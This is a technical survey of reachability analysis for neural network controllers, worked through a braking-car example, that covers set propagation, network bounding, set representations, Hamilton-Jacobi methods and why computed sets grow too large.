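# Multi-step reachability analysis of neural network controllers, and how failed proofs can guide constraints on their behaviour

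## The control loop, the safety question and a braking car as example

Reachability analysis can prove that a system never enters a dangerous state. It computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach from a given range of starting points, then checks whether that set includes any dangerous states. Researchers now apply it to cars, aircraft and spacecraft controlled by neural networks. These networks are often trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller by trial and error until it achieves a high reward, but a high average reward does not guarantee that the controller is safe in the worst case.

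Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, knew of no earlier method that gave guarantees about a neural network acting in a loop with its surroundings. By 2026, tools for this task had their own recurring competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth round, which had four tools and 12 benchmark problems, and in which a fair number of proofs failed. When a proof fails, an engineer has to work out what to change. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, turn the failure into explicit constraints on the controller. The main difficulty is that the action that made a collision inevitable may have come many steps before the collision.

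### The loop

The *plant* is the physical system under control. Its state x is a list of numbers that describes its condition at a given moment. The equation of motion, ẋ = f(x, a), gives the rate at which the state changes under the action a. The *controller* π is a learned function that maps the state to an action, a = π(x). The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because each action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action.

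Every Δ seconds, the controller reads the state and chooses an action, and the plant runs under that action until the next reading. This scheme is called *sample-and-hold* (or zero-order hold), and the interval between two readings is a *control step*.

Whether a controller passes can depend on whether its action is held fixed between readings. In a pendulum benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues report, a network reads the state every 0.05 seconds. It must bring the pendulum's angle into a given range within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails because a simulated run from one corner of the starting region misses the half-second deadline. A result therefore applies only to a particular combination of network, plant and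 sampling scheme.

### A car that has to brake

One car following another makes an example small enough to work by hand. Kresse and colleagues use it as their first benchmark, under the name adaptive cruise control. The car in front drives at constant speed. Two numbers describe the situation: the distance p to the car in front, in metres, and the relative velocity v, in metres per second, which is negative while the gap is closing. The action a is the relative acceleration, anywhere between −100 and 100 m/s². Positive values mean that the rear car brakes, because braking pushes v up towards zero. (The limit is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond any road car, so the stopping distances below are much shorter than a driver would expect.)

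While the action stays fixed, the motion τ seconds after a reading is

p(τ) = p + vτ + ½aτ², v(τ) = v + aτ.

The controller reads the state every 0.1 seconds. Putting τ = 0.1 gives the values p′ and v′ at the next reading:

p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005a, v′ = v + 0.1a.

A collision means that p has fallen to zero or below. How much room does the car need? Under full braking, a = 100, the gap is p + vτ + 50τ². If v is negative, the gap shrinks until the relative velocity reaches zero, at τ = −v/100, and at that moment it measures p − v²/200. The car avoids the collision exactly when this number is positive, which gives the stopping condition

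p > v²/200 for v below 0.

The condition is sufficient, because the car can brake fully until the gap stops closing and then keep its distance for ever. It is also necessary, because no permitted sequence of actions keeps the gap wider than full braking does, so if full braking fails, every other sequence fails too. For a car that is not closing in, p > 0 is enough. At v = −40, the condition requires a gap of 8 metres.

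The car now starts 10 metres behind, closing at 40 m/s, and has 2 metres to spare. The table shows what happens if it brakes fully from the start, and if it brakes fully after a single step with a = 0.

| Time (s) | Brakes at once | Coasts for one step, then brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 10, v = −40 | p = 10, v = −40 |
| 0.1 | p = 6.5, v = −30 | p = 6, v = −40 |
| 0.2 | p = 4, v = −20 | p = 2.5, v = −30 |
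| 0.3 | p = 2.5, v = −10 | p = 0, v = −20: collision |
| 0.4 | p = 2, v = 0 | |

The second car's error is its first action. By the next reading it can no longer avoid a collision, even though it still has 6 metres of road in front of it and brakes as hard as it can at 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. States like that one, where a collision has not happened yet but is unavoidable, belong to the *losing set*. A line of algebra describes that set in this example, but nobody has such a formula for most plants.

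### What a safety proof has to establish

Besides the plant and the controller, a safety question about a loop specifies an initial set, an unsafe set and a horizon. The *initial set* contains all permitted starting states, such as a range of distances and closing speeds. The *unsafe set* contains the states that must never occur, here those with p ≤ 0. The *horizon* is the number of control steps that the claim covers. It can be infinite if the analysis finds a set of states from which one more step leads only to states already in that set. The question is whether any trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set within the horizon.

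The trajectory includes the moments between readings. For example, a car might be 0.1 metres behind another, closing at 5 m/s and braking fully. At the next reading the equations give p′ = 0.1 and v′ = 5, so the gap is the same as before but now opening. But halfway through the step, at 0.05 seconds, p was −0.025, so the cars had already collided. Checking only the sampled states would miss this collision. The stopping condition excludes the starting state, since v²/200 is 0.125, which is more than the gap of 0.1. For the same reason, Kresse and colleagues require p to stay positive at all times. They compute the states at each reading and also a *tube* containing every state the plant passes through between readings.

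Many tasks also have a *goal set*, and a *reach-avoid* specification requires the system to reach it without touching the unsafe set. In the navigation benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, a robot starts near the point (3, 3), has to stay clear of a square obstacle for six seconds, and has to be inside a square around the origin at the end. Kresse and colleagues instead treat the goal as terminal, so their analysis drops a trajectory once it has entered the goal safely. Their definition of safety then covers each trajectory only until it arrives. A trajectory that never arrives can still satisfy this definition by staying out of the unsafe set up to the horizon, so a safety certificate does not by itself prove that the machine reaches its goal.

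Tools can rarely compute the exact set of reachable states, so they compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains all the reachable states and usually some others. An over-approximation is *sound* if it includes every trajectory that the real system could take. If a sound over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, the system cannot reach an unsafe state, and the controller is *certified safe*. An overlap does not prove that the controller is unsafe, because the overlapping states may all be ones that the system can never reach.

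### Checking the network is not enough

Much of the work on verifying neural networks addresses the simpler question of whether every input in a fixed region produces an output that meets a fixed condition. For instance, an image classifier should give the same label to all slightly altered copies of a photograph. A separate competition, VNN-COMP, covers problems of this type.

A controller can pass such a check and still crash. Suppose an engineer requires the network to brake fully whenever the gap is below 5 metres and closing, and a tool proves that it always does. At 5 metres and a closing speed of 40 m/s, the car hits the one in front after about 0.16 seconds of full braking. The proof is correct, but the rule is wrong. To write the right rule, the engineer would already have to know the stopping condition, which means having solved the multi-step problem some other way. For an analysis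 of the whole loop, the engineer only has to specify the unsafe set, because the analysis computes the consequences of each action.

That makes it the harder computation. As Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, the network's outputs influence its own next inputs, so any looseness in the bounds on one output widens the set of states at the next step, and the looseness compounds. Akintunde and colleagues avoided loose bounds on a small pendulum problem. They wrote the network and the plant as one system of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, added a fresh copy of the constraints for each control step, and gave the system to a standard solver. One step took the solver 0.06 seconds. Eight steps, which cover 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's motion, took between 77 and 150 seconds depending on the property. The answers were exact only for an approximation of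 the pendulum, because the method needs piecewise-linear equations and the team had trained further networks to imitate the sine and cosine in the pendulum's motion.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

An analysis of the loop can end in three ways. *Verified* means a sound over-approximation avoids the unsafe set and, if the task requires it, ends inside the goal. *Falsified* means the tool has found a concrete trajectory that violates the specification. *Unknown* means it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that falsification is good at exposing errors but provides no guarantee when it finds none, so a thousand simulations without a violation still leave the result unknown. Tools often combine falsification with proof. CORA, an entrant in the 2026 competition,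 first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes it with guaranteed bounds, because an ordinary simulation is not sound. If none does, CORA attempts the proof.

A result of "unknown" means that the analysis was inconclusive, and the controller may still be safe. One of the competition's benchmarks is a double pendulum whose angles and angular velocities have to stay within fixed bounds for one second. CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach cut the initial set into 225 pieces and verified the same controller in 67 seconds, while JuliaReach used 72 pieces and took almost 14 minutes to verify it. CORA's bounds were too loose to show that the controller was safe.

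Better tools and more computing time will therefore resolve many "unknown" verdicts, but they cannot eliminate them all. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) studied systems that combine a finite number of modes with continuously changing quantities, such as a water tank whose level rises or falls at different rates depending on the position of a valve. Reachability is *undecidable* for such systems in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. This is true even if the only continuous quantities are clocks and just one of them can be paused.

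Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) show in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that the question remains intractable even when the plant is simple. Their plant only copies the controller's output into the next state. The controller is a feedforward network of *ReLU* units, which compute max(0, z) of a weighted sum z. It has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

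The proof works by making this loop run arbitrary programs. A two-counter machine is a very simple computer with two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions: add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it ever stops. The current line and the two counters fully describe the machine at any moment, and these three numbers serve as the state of the plant. For each instruction, the network contains a small block of units and a switch that outputs 1 if the current line is that instruction's line ℓ and 0 otherwise. ReLU units can build the switch: with z = max(0, line − ℓ + 1), the expression max(0, z − 2·max(0, z − 1)) is 1 when the line equals ℓ and 0 for every other whole number. The block whose switch is on carries out its instruction, the others pass their inputs through unchanged,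 and the last layer subtracts the surplus copies. Each pass through the network performs one step of the program, and the loop feeds the result into the next pass. The loop reaches the state "last line" exactly when the program stops, so no tool can always decide reachability.

The construction relies on counters that can grow without bound and on an unlimited number of steps, and it has little in common with a cruise controller. It rules out a general procedure, but a particular loop may still have an answer, as the braking car does. For a class of plants that includes linear car-following models, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a systematic search will eventually find a reachable bad state if there is one, but such a search may run forever on a safe loop.

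The safety question becomes decidable when the number of steps is fixed, at least for piecewise-linear plants. Akintunde and colleagues prove that it is then NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. For an unlimited number of steps, they propose extending the horizon until no new states appear. This gives a correct answer if it finishes, but it may never finish. Most tools compute over-approximations instead of exact results. This lets them handle nonlinear plants and longer horizons, but they sometimes return "unknown" where a tighter computation would have settled the question.

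## How reachable states are computed step by step

Most tools compute reachable sets by repeating the same calculations at each control step. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls this scheme *set propagation*. Each repetition starts from a set Xₖ that contains every state the system can be in at reading k, and the first starts from the initial set X₀.

1. Bound the controller: find a set of actions that contains the network's choice at every state in Xₖ.
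2. Advance the plant: from Xₖ and those actions, find a set Xₖ₊₁ that contains every possible state at the next reading.
3. Enclose the tube between the two readings.
4. Test whether the tube overlaps the unsafe set. If it does not, start again from Xₖ₊₁.

Each calculation is sound, so if Xₖ contains all the states the system can actually reach at reading k, Xₖ₊₁ contains all those it can reach at the next reading. By induction, the same holds for every later reading.

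Manganaris and colleagues write that researchers developed the scheme by combining two existing kinds of software, one for bounding neural networks and one for following sets through differential equations. According to Wang and colleagues, the first combinations gave very loose results, mainly because they ignored how the controller and the plant interact.

### Bounding the network

Suppose that two ReLU units control the braking car:

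u = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), with x = −v/10 − 1 and a = 100u.

This controller does not use the distance. It does nothing while the gap is steady or opening, brakes with a = −10v at closing speeds up to 10 m/s, and brakes fully above that. If the relative velocity v ranges from −20 to 0, then x ranges from −1 to 1 and the true range of u is 0 to 1.

*Interval arithmetic* replaces each quantity with its lowest and highest values. The first unit ranges over [0, 2] and the second over [0, 1], so their difference lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. This bound is sound but three times as wide as the true range. The difference could equal −1 only if x were −1 in the first unit and 1 in the second.

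*Linear relaxation* avoids this by keeping x in the formula. On this range x + 1 is never negative, so relu(x + 1) is simply x + 1. The second unit has a kink at zero, but two straight lines enclose it:

αx ≤ relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Subtracting the second unit from the first gives

(x + 1)/2 ≤ u ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

The left side is never below 0. With α = 1 the right side is 1, so the linear bounds give the exact range [0, 1].

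Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the same idea works for large networks. Their verifier builds on CROWN, a method for computing linear bounds, and on a software library for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, or LiRPA. The method treats a network as a graph of simple operations and encloses each one between two linear functions. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the enclosure is

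αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation. A sine can be bounded by tangent and secant lines. The bounds on a product yz follow from the bounds on y and z. For example, if y ≥ l₁ and z ≥ l₂, then (y − l₁)(z − l₂) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives the linear lower bound yz ≥ l₂y + l₁z − l₁l₂.

The method then works backwards from the output. To get a lower bound, it replaces each operation with its lower line if the operation's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This is why the lower bound on u above used the upper line for relu(x). At the input, the method has a single linear function of the state. To minimize this function over a box, it uses the lower limit of every coordinate with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of every other coordinate. A pass takes about as much computation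 as a gradient. The lines for each unit depend on the range of that unit's input, which the method finds by running the same procedure on the part of the network before it.

A tight range for the action does not guarantee a tight range for the next state, because the next velocity, v′ = v + 0.1a, depends on v both directly and through a. The table compares four bounds for the same controller, with v between −20 and 0.

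| Bound on the action | Range of a | Computed range of v′ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −100 to 200 | −30 to 20 |
| Exact range, with no link to v | 0 to 100 | −20 to 10 |
| Linear, α = 1: −5v ≤ a ≤ 100 | 0 to 100 | −10 to 10 |
| Linear, α = 0: −5v ≤ a ≤ −10v | 0 to 200 | −10 to 0 |

The true range of v′ is −10 to 0. The last row gives exactly this range, even though its range for a is twice as wide as it should be. This is because its upper limit on a falls as the closing speed falls, and the two occurrences of v cancel. The best slope α therefore depends on which quantity the tool must bound. For plants that move in discrete steps, Li and colleagues combine the network and the plant in one graph and bound the next state directly.

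The second row corresponds to a shortcut from earlier work that Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) identify in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. The shortcut first bounds the possible actions, then applies both extremes at every state. This is too pessimistic, since the controller would hardly ever output both extremes at the same state. Everett and colleagues instead keep the linear relation between the controller's measurements and its actions.

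### States between readings

For the braking car, the tube follows from the formula for the gap. Kresse and colleagues start from a box with p between p₁ and p₂ and v between v₁ and v₂, and hold one known action a. Starting further back or closing more slowly always leaves a larger gap later on, so the smallest gap at any time τ comes from the corner (p₁, v₁). The lower limit of the tube is the minimum of

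p₁ + v₁τ + ½aτ²

over the control step. A quadratic can only have its minimum or maximum at the two ends of the interval or at its stationary point, τ = −v₁/a, if that lies inside the interval. The upper limit is the maximum of the same expression with p₂ and v₂. The velocity changes at a constant rate, so its limits are always at the ends.

If p is between 0.4 and 0.5 metres and v is between −8 and −6 m/s, the lower curve under full braking is 0.4 − 8τ + 50τ². It is 0.4 metres at the start and 0.1 metres at the next reading, but it reaches a minimum of 0.08 metres between them, at τ = 0.08 seconds. Since this minimum is above zero, the whole tube is too, and the step is safe.

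Kresse and colleagues' implementation cuts each control step into ten time segments and encloses each segment separately, which avoids pairing positions from early in the step with velocities from late in it. If a segment appears to touch the unsafe set, they repeat the check with 100 segments before accepting the failure.

Most plants have no such formula for their motion. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use a standard method that guesses an enclosure and then checks it. The method, called *Picard iteration*, rewrites the equation of motion as an integral:

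x(τ) = x(0) + ∫ f(x(s), a) ds, with s running from 0 to τ.

The guess consists of a polynomial in τ and an error interval. The tool substitutes the guess into the right-hand side and computes the left-hand side. If the new error interval lies inside the old one, the true motion stays within the enclosure throughout the period. Otherwise, the tool widens the interval and tries again.

The equation ẋ = −x, starting from x = 1 and running for 0.1 seconds, is a simple example of the check. The polynomial is 1 − τ and the guessed error interval is [−0.01, 0.01]. Integrating gives 1 − τ + τ²/2, plus or minus at most 0.001. The new error lies in [−0.001, 0.006], which is inside the guessed interval. So x(τ) lies between 1 − τ − 0.001 and 1 − τ + 0.006 for every τ up to 0.1, and at τ = 0.1, x is between 0.899 and 0.906. The exact value is about 0.905. A guess of [−0.001, 0.001] would have failed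 the check, because the new error could reach 0.0051.

Shen and Chou divide each control step into many short periods and apply this check to each one. They hold the action fixed by adding it to the state variables with a rate of change of zero, which preserves the link between each action and its starting state in the bounds.

### From one step to a proof for all time

After T control steps, the tool has covered everything the system can do up to that point. If each Xₖ is a collection of boxes B, and A(B) contains the controller's actions on B, the complete reachable set is

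Reach(T) = the union of Tube(B, A(B)) over all boxes B in Xₖ and all k from 0 to T − 1.

Kresse and colleagues use this formula with a single action for each box. They certify the controller as safe up to horizon T if Reach(T) avoids the unsafe set.

For an infinite horizon, the tool also tests after each step whether the new sets lie inside the previous ones:

union of Xₖ₊₁ ⊆ union of Xₖ.

Suppose this holds and all the tubes up to and including the one from Xₖ are safe. Any trajectory that is in Xₖ at one reading is in Xₖ₊₁ at the next, and therefore in Xₖ again. The tube from Xₖ is safe, so the trajectory is safe between those readings, and the same argument applies to every later step. This is called the *fixed-point certificate*.

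We can obtain such a certificate for the two-unit controller if the car starts 8 to 10 metres behind and v is between −10 and 0. On this range the first unit is always active and the second is always inactive, so the linear bounds are exact and give a = −10v. One step later, v′ = v − v = 0 and p′ = p + 0.05v, which lies between 7.5 and 10. Some of these states lie outside the starting box, so the test fails after the first step. In the second step, v = 0 gives a = 0, so the set stays the same and the test succeeds. Because the gap never fell below 7.5 metres, the car is safe for ever.

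The same analysis fails if it uses only the range of actions, 0 to 100. It then has to allow for a car that closes at 10 m/s and never brakes, so the smallest computed gap shrinks by a metre at each step and reaches zero at the eighth reading. This collision is spurious because the real car has stopped closing after 0.1 seconds.

### How to store a set

The result also depends on the shapes a tool can store. Take the same starting box and write it as p = 9 + β₁ and v = −5 + 5β₂, where β₁ and β₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1. After one step of full braking,

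p′ = 9 + β₁ + 0.5β₂ and v′ = 5 + 5β₂.

Because β₂ appears in both formulas, the cars that end up closest also have the lowest velocities. The set is a parallelogram, and the smallest box around it also contains the state p′ = 7.5, v′ = 10, which no car can reach. A set written as a centre plus a list of vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1, is a *zonotope*. The other common representations extend zonotopes or replace their straight edges with curves.

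| Representation | What the tool stores | What survives from step to step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | A lower and an upper limit for each coordinate | The range of each coordinate | Very low |
| Zonotope | A centre and vectors with factors from −1 to 1 | Linear relations between coordinates | The list of vectors grows, so tools have to shorten it |
| Star set | A similar form, with linear inequalities on the factors | Exact ReLU outputs, if the tool splits the set at each kink | The number of sets can double at each unit |
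| Hybrid zonotope | A zonotope with linear equations and extra factors that are either −1 or 1 | Exact ReLU outputs in a single object | Each two-valued factor can double the number of pieces |
| Taylor model | A polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an error interval | Curved relations to the starting state | The number of terms rises steeply with dimension and degree |
| Polynomial zonotope | A zonotope that also allows products of factors | Curved relations between coordinates | The degree grows, so tools have to cut it back |

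Wang and colleagues distinguish methods that enclose only the range of the reachable states from methods that enclose the function from starting state to current state. Taylor models can enclose this function, which suits large initial sets and strongly nonlinear plants, but the polynomials take a lot of computation. Shen and Chou limit this computation by allowing only linear terms and a few quadratic ones. For n state variables, they store on the order of n² numbers, while a full quadratic would need about n³.

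Their format also avoids losing information between the controller and the plant. Earlier tools converted the Taylor model into a box before bounding the network, which discarded the relations it contained. Shen and Chou require the lower and upper bounds on the network to have the same slope, so the pair is itself a linear Taylor model and needs no conversion. For the two-unit controller on the wider range of speeds, the shared slope means α = ½. This gives v′ between −10 and 5, which is tighter than the range obtained from the exact range of actions without the link to v, but looser than the range from the best linear bounds.

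Tools often use different representations for the network and the plant. In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, JuliaReach used zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, and CROWN-Reach combined linear bounds with Taylor models. CORA used polynomial zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, had one algorithm based on intervals and another based on polytopes, which are sets with flat sides.

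#### Chebyshev polynomials

Polynomial zonotopes handle sums and products exactly, but a sigmoid or a fraction such as 1/(1 + x²) must first be replaced with a polynomial. This is usually a Taylor expansion, which is most accurate at the centre of the set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that using a Taylor expansion limits how wide the set can be.

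The reason lies in the complex plane. A Taylor expansion converges only in a disc around its centre, and the disc ends at the nearest point where the function becomes infinite. Controllers that blend two modes often use a sigmoid gate 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), where a small τ makes the switch sharp. The gate is smooth for all real x but becomes infinite at x = ±iπτ. An expansion centred at m therefore has radius

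d = √(m² + π²τ²).

For τ = 0.1, the radius of convergence d is 1.05 at m = 1 but only 0.31 at m = 0, where the controller switches. If the set extends further than d from its centre, adding terms to the polynomial increases the error.

A Chebyshev expansion approximates the function over the whole interval instead of around one point. It converges inside an ellipse around the interval in the complex plane, and this ellipse can be thin enough to exclude the function's singularities. A wider set therefore needs a higher-degree polynomial, but the expansion still converges. Xie and Alanwar compare Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures of 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, using polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide.

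The benefit depends on the plant and the controller. When every equation is already a polynomial, as in the braking car's motion, the two methods give identical results. The published certificates also cover only a discrete-time model that jumps from one reading to the next. To cover the real motion, a tool would have to add the error of the numerical integration and an enclosure of the states between readings. Xie and Alanwar describe how to make both additions but omit them because they would affect the two methods equally.

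#### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one reading to the next, so its action depends on the past as well as on the current physical state. The set Xₖ alone is therefore not enough to bound the next action. A tool also has to track which hidden states can occur with which physical states.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes reachable states with hybrid zonotopes. At each layer, the method joins the set of hidden states from the previous time step with the set of outputs from the layer before. The joined set reuses the factors the two sets share, so it excludes combinations that cannot happen. The method does not require unrolling the network into a much larger one with a copy for every time step.

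An exact result needs a two-valued factor for every ReLU whose input can change sign, and these factors accumulate over layers and steps. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of factors. They choose which ReLUs to relax by ranking them by the area of the triangle that a linear relaxation would put around each one. Even without relaxation, the result is exact only for their model of the loop, in which a second recurrent network replaces the plant.

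The method also records pairs of starting and later states, so it can be used to work backward and find which starting states lead to a given target set after t steps.

### Disturbances and errors in the measured state

Real plants do not follow their equations exactly, and controllers do not see the exact state. Everett and colleagues include both problems in a linear plant model:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + c + ω, yₜ = Cᵀxₜ + ν.

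Here y is what the controller measures. The disturbance ω and the measurement error ν can take any value within known limits, and the analysis needs no assumption about which values are likely.

Disturbances and measurement errors enter the cycle at different places. A disturbance ω acts on the plant, so the tool adds every possible ω to the next set of states. In a benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, for instance, a steered vehicle's acceleration may differ from the command by up to 0.0001 at any moment. A measurement error acts on the controller, so the tool has to bound the network's output over every value that might be measured, which is a larger set than the true states. The plant still moves from the true state.

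The braking car's controller was proved safe for all time with perfect measurements, but a measurement error can make it crash. Suppose the speed sensor always shows a relative velocity 1 m/s too high, and the car starts 8 metres behind the one in front, closing at 10 m/s. The controller receives a reading of −9 m/s and brakes at 90 m/s², which leaves a true relative velocity of −1 m/s. From then on the sensor reads zero, so the controller does nothing, and the car keeps closing at 1 m/s until it hits the one in front about 7.5 seconds later.

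When a controller estimates the state from camera images, it is hard to say how large the error can be. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the estimated state as the true state plus an error e, and assume the worst e within set limits at every moment. They note that one can always choose limits wide enough to contain every error that occurs in use. But wider limits make the proof harder, and if a real error exceeds them, the guarantee no longer applies.

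### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Lin and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes a *value function* V over the state space instead of propagating sets forward. The computation starts from a function l(x) that is zero or negative exactly at the unsafe states. V(x, t) is the lowest value of l the system reaches between time t and the horizon, starting from x, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. Some control can guarantee safety up to the horizon exactly when V(x, t) is positive.

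For the braking car, l is the gap p. Over a horizon long enough for the car to stop closing, V is the smallest gap under full braking:

V = p − v²/200 for v below 0, and V = p otherwise.

The states with V ≤ 0 are therefore the car's losing set, and V > 0 is the stopping condition. For other plants, a solver finds V from the equation

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, where H = max over a, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, a, d).

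H is the fastest rate at which the control can raise V against the worst disturbance d. The car's value function satisfies this equation. For v below 0, ∇V · f = v − va/100. This is largest at a = 100, where it equals zero, so full braking is the best action. V does not change with time over such a long horizon, and l − V = v²/200 is positive, so the minimum in the equation is zero.

To verify a controller, Lin and colleagues replace the best action with the controller's action and take the minimum over disturbances and measurement errors. This can be exact for simple controllers. In one example, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and estimates its distance from the centreline with a wing-mounted camera, and the method also produces the sequence of errors that would cause a failure. For a neural network, they first use a network verifier to bound the possible actions at each state, then assume the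 worst action within those bounds. The result is still sound, but it becomes pessimistic again.

Set propagation computes only the states reachable from one initial set, whereas a value function V covers every starting state and shows how close each one comes to failure. But the usual solvers store V on a grid over the whole state space. With 100 points per coordinate, the braking car needs 10,000 grid points, and a plant with six state variables needs a trillion. The closed-loop equation of Lin and colleagues lets the action change at every instant, so their proof applies to controllers that react continuously, and a separate proof is needed for those that hold their action between readings.

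## Why the computed sets grow too large, and how tools tighten them

A computed set can grow at every step even when the real system settles down. For example, suppose a plant has a single state variable, x′ = x + u, and the controller is u = −0.5x. Each step halves the state, because x − 0.5x = 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.031 and 0.031 after five steps.

A tool that stores only intervals computes the range of the action, [−0.5, 0.5], and adds it to the range of the state, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same time, but the controller outputs −0.5 at x = 1. Each step starts from the previous step's wider interval, so the half-width grows by a factor of 1.5 per step.

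| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True half-width | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Computed half-width | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 | 7.59 |

After five steps, the computed interval is 243 times as wide as the true one. If the unsafe set begins at x = 2, the proof fails at the second step, although no real trajectory goes above 1.

### Where the extra states come from

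All the growth in this example occurs because the tool treats the state and the action as if they could vary independently, a mistake called *lost dependence*. The same mistake made the range of the braking car's next velocity too wide.

*Wrapping* can enlarge a set even if the tool models the controller exactly. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees around the origin. Eight steps make a full turn, so a square set of states ends up where it began. A tool that stores sets as upright boxes must enclose the tilted square in an upright one after every step, and the upright square is √2 times as wide. After eight steps, the computed square is 16 times as wide as the true one.

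The *relaxation of the network* also adds error, which grows with the size of the set. If the input of a ReLU ranges from −w to w, the upper line of the relaxation passes w/2 above the true output at zero, so doubling the range doubles the gap. With a wider set, the input ranges of more units also cross zero, and those units then need a relaxation too. A loose set at one step therefore makes the bounds at the next step looser. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) observe in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* that most verification methods become more conservative as the sets grow.

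*Frequent control steps* make the problem worse, because a tool that adds error at each step then adds more error per second. Control engineers usually want a high frequency so that the controller can react to newer measurements. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that this conflicts with verification, because a slower controller can be easier to prove safe.

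An emergency braking system shows how severe the effect can be. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, study a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and decides from camera images how hard to brake. They train a second network to generate an image from the distance and a few variables that represent the surroundings, because nobody can specify the set of all images a camera might record. They then analyse the generator and the controller as one network, so any proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

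Cai and colleagues divide distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, so each cell is 0.6 metres long. After each step, their analysis replaces the computed set with all the cells that the set touches. In the slowest row of cells, the car moves at no more than 0.3 m/s, or 1.5 centimetres in a control step of 0.05 seconds. That is enough to touch the neighbouring cell, so the next step starts from the whole of that cell, up to 0.6 metres closer to the obstacle. The analysis therefore allows this slow car to advance at up to 12 m/s and eventually hit the obstacle from any distance. Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe this way.

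### Carrying bounds across several steps

In the one-variable example, a tool can remove the error by keeping the formula instead of the interval. It stores x₁ = 0.5x₀, x₂ = 0.25x₀, and so on up to x₅ = 0.03125x₀ before inserting the range of x₀. With a ReLU network in the loop, the tool stores two linear functions of the starting state, one below the true value and one above it. The gap between them still grows from step to step, but the tool keeps the relations between the coordinates and between the time steps.

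*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) compares two ways of using a network verifier on a loop. The recursive way computes a set after each step and uses it as the starting set for the next. *One-shot analysis* joins t copies of the loop into one large network and bounds its output directly from the initial set.

They prove that one-shot bounds are at least as tight as recursive bounds for a large class of verifiers. These verifiers describe each network layer by constraints, and the constraints for different layers share no auxiliary variables. The class includes exact methods with yes-or-no variables, linear programming, and linear bounds propagated backwards from the output. In a one-shot problem, the constraints must connect every intermediate state to a starting state. The recursive problem requires only that the intermediate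 state lies in the stored set. Every solution of the one-shot problem therefore also solves the recursive one, which may have further solutions and so a wider range.

The result does not hold for every verifier. When Chen and colleagues tried linear bounds propagated forwards from the input, on a network that imitates an oscillator, the one-shot bounds were looser than the recursive ones after only two steps.

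One-shot analysis takes much more computation because the network grows with the horizon. In a test with a pole balancing on a cart, the recursive boxes were far too large within eight steps, while the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30. But the first eight steps took 161.3 seconds in one shot and only 3.1 seconds recursively. Chen and colleagues recommend joining as many steps as time and memory allow. A tool can also tighten the recursive sets by storing a shape with more sides than a box, though each step then takes more computation.

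Cai and colleagues analyse a few steps together. One of their systems steers an aircraft along a taxiway using one camera image per second. An earlier method bounded the steering angle first and then combined the extreme angles with the extreme positions. Cai and colleagues include the plant's equations in the analysis of the network, which preserves the link between state and action. They also analyse two steps together, so the result is rounded to whole cells half as often. The set eventually stopped changing in every version, at 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with their method on single steps and 240 with their method on pairs of steps.

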